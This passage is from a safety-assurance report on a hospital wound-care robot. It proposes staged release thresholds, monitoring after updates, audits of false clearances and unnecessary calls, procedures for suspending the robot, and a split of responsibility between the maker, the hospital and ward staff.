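Until these objections are answered, the hospital should reject the top claim. It can still approve a staged release that would supply the missing evidence.

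### Four stages of release

The robot does the same job at each stage, with less supervision as the evidence improves. The thresholds below are proposals for the wound-care robot:

| Stage | What happens | When to move forward | When to move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decisions recorded only | The robot drives to the door and records its decision; a nurse delivers the kit | It clears no prohibited room in 300 real or staged checks, and dummy lines stay in place in the pull tests | Not applicable; the maker fixes any fault and the count restarts |
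| 2. Staff beside the robot | The robot attempts every permitted job, including those it would refuse | At most three failures in 500 cleared deliveries, and no contact with a line | To stage 1 if it clears a prohibited room or fails more than three times |
| 3. Staff nearby | The robot enters alone when it clears a job; a nurse on the corridor knows it is inside | 3,000 entries without harm, and staff answer 95% of urgent calls within a minute | To stage 2 after four false clearances in a month or any contact with a line |
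| 4. Alone in listed rooms | Staff respond only when the robot calls | The robot can start work in another room, at stage 2 | To stage 3 after four false clearances in a month or if responses slow down; out of service after any injury |

Hawkins and colleagues' AMLAS guidance calls the first kind of test a *shadow deployment*, in which the new system runs in the real environment while a proven one does the work. It also gives the example of software for diagnosing eye disease that advises hospital clinicians for six months while they make every decision. This stage can't show how often the wound-care robot would fail at the job, because the robot never tries it. But the nurse can note whether the table was clear, whether a line was in the way and whether the patient was awake. Comparing her notes with the robot's record tests the robot's perception without exposing patients to its arm.

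At ten cleared deliveries a day, stage 2 takes about 50 days and stage 3 about ten months. The hospital may find this frustratingly slow, but if it stopped after 300 entries without harm, the true rate of harm could still be one in 100.

The hospital can't rely on the nurse in the corridor to prevent injuries at stage 3. In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues note that a human driver can take around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over from the automation. A nurse has to notice the problem, reach the room and work out what has happened, while an infusion line can come out in a second. She can limit the harm after a failure, so this stage is safer than leaving the robot alone, but the hospital shouldn't start it unless the evidence from stage 2 is good.

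A monthly limit of four false clearances gives the hospital a reasonable warning without too many false alarms. If the true failure rate is still 0.4%, the robot will reach the limit by chance in about 3% of months, or once every two and a half years. If the rate has risen to 2%, it will reach the limit in about 85% of months. If the rate has risen to only 1%, it will reach the limit in about a third of months, so someone should also watch the trend.

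*Humanoid Robots in the Operating Room* (Kernbach, Brat and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, July 2026) proposes widening permission by task, starting with pre-clinical validation, then moving from low-risk tasks to more complex and risky assistance. This makes sense for a general-purpose humanoid, which could do many different jobs. The wound-care robot has only one job, so its stages reduce supervision instead. A hospital that wants to do both should make one change at a time. Otherwise, if failures rise, it won't know whether the harder task or the nurse's absence caused them.

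A hospital could also loosen supervision after a fixed number of patients. For example, a nurse might accompany the robot for the first 100 patients, review the records of each delivery up to the 500th and then check a weekly sample. A patient count is simple to administer, but it should be only a minimum requirement for moving to the next stage, because a robot that had failed 20 times in 500 deliveries would also meet it.

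Only the hospital's review group should be able to move the robot to the next stage of permission, unlike in competence-aware systems, where feedback from individual staff can raise a robot's autonomy.

### Changes after approval

Approval applies to one version of the robot in one set of rooms. When something changes, the safety case helps the team work out which evidence it has to renew:

| Change | Claims it could affect | What the hospital does |
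|---|---|---|
| New wording on the robot's screen | Staff response | Tries it with nurses during a busy shift |
| New camera or self-assessment software | Self-assessment, prohibitions | Replays stored recordings, then returns to stage 1 |
| New arm software or gripper | Self-assessment, independent stop | Repeats the pull tests, then returns to stage 2 |
| New bed or furniture | Self-assessment | Takes the room off the list and returns to stage 2 there |
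| Move to another ward | All four | Returns to stage 1 |
| Fewer nurses on duty | Staff response | Stops unaccompanied entry until response times recover |

Engineers can partly automate this. *ACCESS* (2024) describes a method for linking each part of a safety case to the designs and test results it depends on and evaluating them together. The researchers demonstrate it on an underwater vehicle and explain how the case could also use data from the vehicle in operation. The method should make outdated evidence easier to find, but a person still has to judge whether a change such as a new bed affects the safety case.

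Robots that learn from a whole fleet need particular care. Suppose the maker retrains the software on recordings from 50 hospitals, each with the same number of deliveries, and sends every robot the new version. The fleet's failure rate could fall from 0.4% to 0.3% while the rate at one hospital rises from 0.4% to 2%. The maker should therefore give each hospital results from rooms like its own. It should also release numbered versions that don't change between updates, because a robot that keeps learning on the ward may no longer behave as it did when the team tested it.

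Some changes happen without notice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a system's surroundings change throughout its life and that these changes are hard to recognise in a complex environment. Paterson and colleagues recommend two kinds of monitoring. *Online* monitoring checks the software against its safety requirements while it runs, so that the robot can switch to a safer mode. In *offline* monitoring, people check whether the requirements themselves still suit the place. For example, the robot can detect that a bed no longer matches its map, but a nurse has to point out that the ward now admits more confused patients.

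The team can attach a measurement to each claim, as *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends, following the safety standard UL 4600. For the wound-care robot, these might be the monthly number of false clearances, the number of prohibited rooms cleared, the force recorded in each protective stop and the time staff take to answer. If a measurement exceeds its limit, the claim is in doubt even if nobody has been hurt. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides argument templates for both initial deployment and later operation.

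### Auditing both kinds of error

Routine records will miss some errors of each kind. For example, a frightened patient may tell nobody. A nurse should therefore visit the patient after one in 20 unaccompanied deliveries, check the table and any lines, and ask how the delivery went. At ten deliveries a day, this would be about 180 visits a year. If the nurses found no hidden failures, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as about 1.6%.

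Unnecessary calls need a different audit, because when the robot calls for help instead of entering, the team can't tell whether it would have succeeded alone. Software should pick one in ten refused jobs at random, leaving out prohibited rooms, and have the robot attempt them with a nurse beside it. If staff chose the jobs, they would probably pick easy rooms at quiet times. With one attempt a day, the team could estimate the share of unnecessary calls to within about 14 percentage points after a month and 4 points after a year.

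*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance* (2026) warns that assuring a system's safety throughout its life is often expensive. These audits are an example. If an accompanied attempt takes a nurse ten minutes, five more than delivering the kit herself, and each follow-up visit takes five, the audits use about 7.5 minutes a day. That is a quarter of the half-hour a day that the robot saves at this threshold. The hospital should include this time when it decides whether the robot is worth having, since staff usually drop audits first when a ward is busy.

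### Who can withdraw permission

Taking permission away should be much easier than granting it. A patient can refuse a visit at any time, and any nurse should be able to bar the robot from a room immediately, without giving a reason or waiting for data. The ward manager can suspend it across the ward, and the hospital's clinical safety officer can suspend it throughout the building. The maker should be able to suspend the whole fleet if it discovers a fault.

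A suspension should cancel new entries, but it must not freeze a robot beside a bed. It should let a robot that is already inside a room leave, unless the robot is touching something. Nurses with outstanding requests also need a message telling them to deliver the kits themselves. Only the review group should restore permission, after it has found the cause and chosen the stage at which the robot restarts.

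### How responsibility divides

| Who | Responsible for | Should not have to |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Evidence for the self-assessment and the stop; advance notice of updates; investigating faults across the fleet | Guess how quickly nurses on a particular ward respond |
| Hospital | The list of rooms, accurate records, enough staff to answer calls, and the decision to accept the risk | Accept the maker's evidence without seeing the test results |
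| Ward staff | Honest checks before entry, answering calls, and reporting failures and near misses | Watch the robot continuously or make up for its known faults |

If makers and hospitals rely on ward staff to catch everything else, the safety case needs evidence that staff can do it. In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues give several reasons why relying on people in this way doesn't work well. People are generally bad at monitoring a machine that rarely needs intervention, and they lose their skills if they seldom take over. They may also override a robot that is behaving safely because they don't understand what it is doing.

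Suppose the robot pulls out an infusion line half an hour after a nurse confirmed that the lines were out of the way. If the safety case limits confirmations to ten minutes and the software accepted an older one, the maker is at fault. If the hospital extended the limit to reduce interruptions, it is responsible for that decision. If the nurse gave a new confirmation without looking, she made a mistake, but investigators should also ask how many confirmations she had to give that shift and whether anyone had already told the hospital that nurses were too busy to check.
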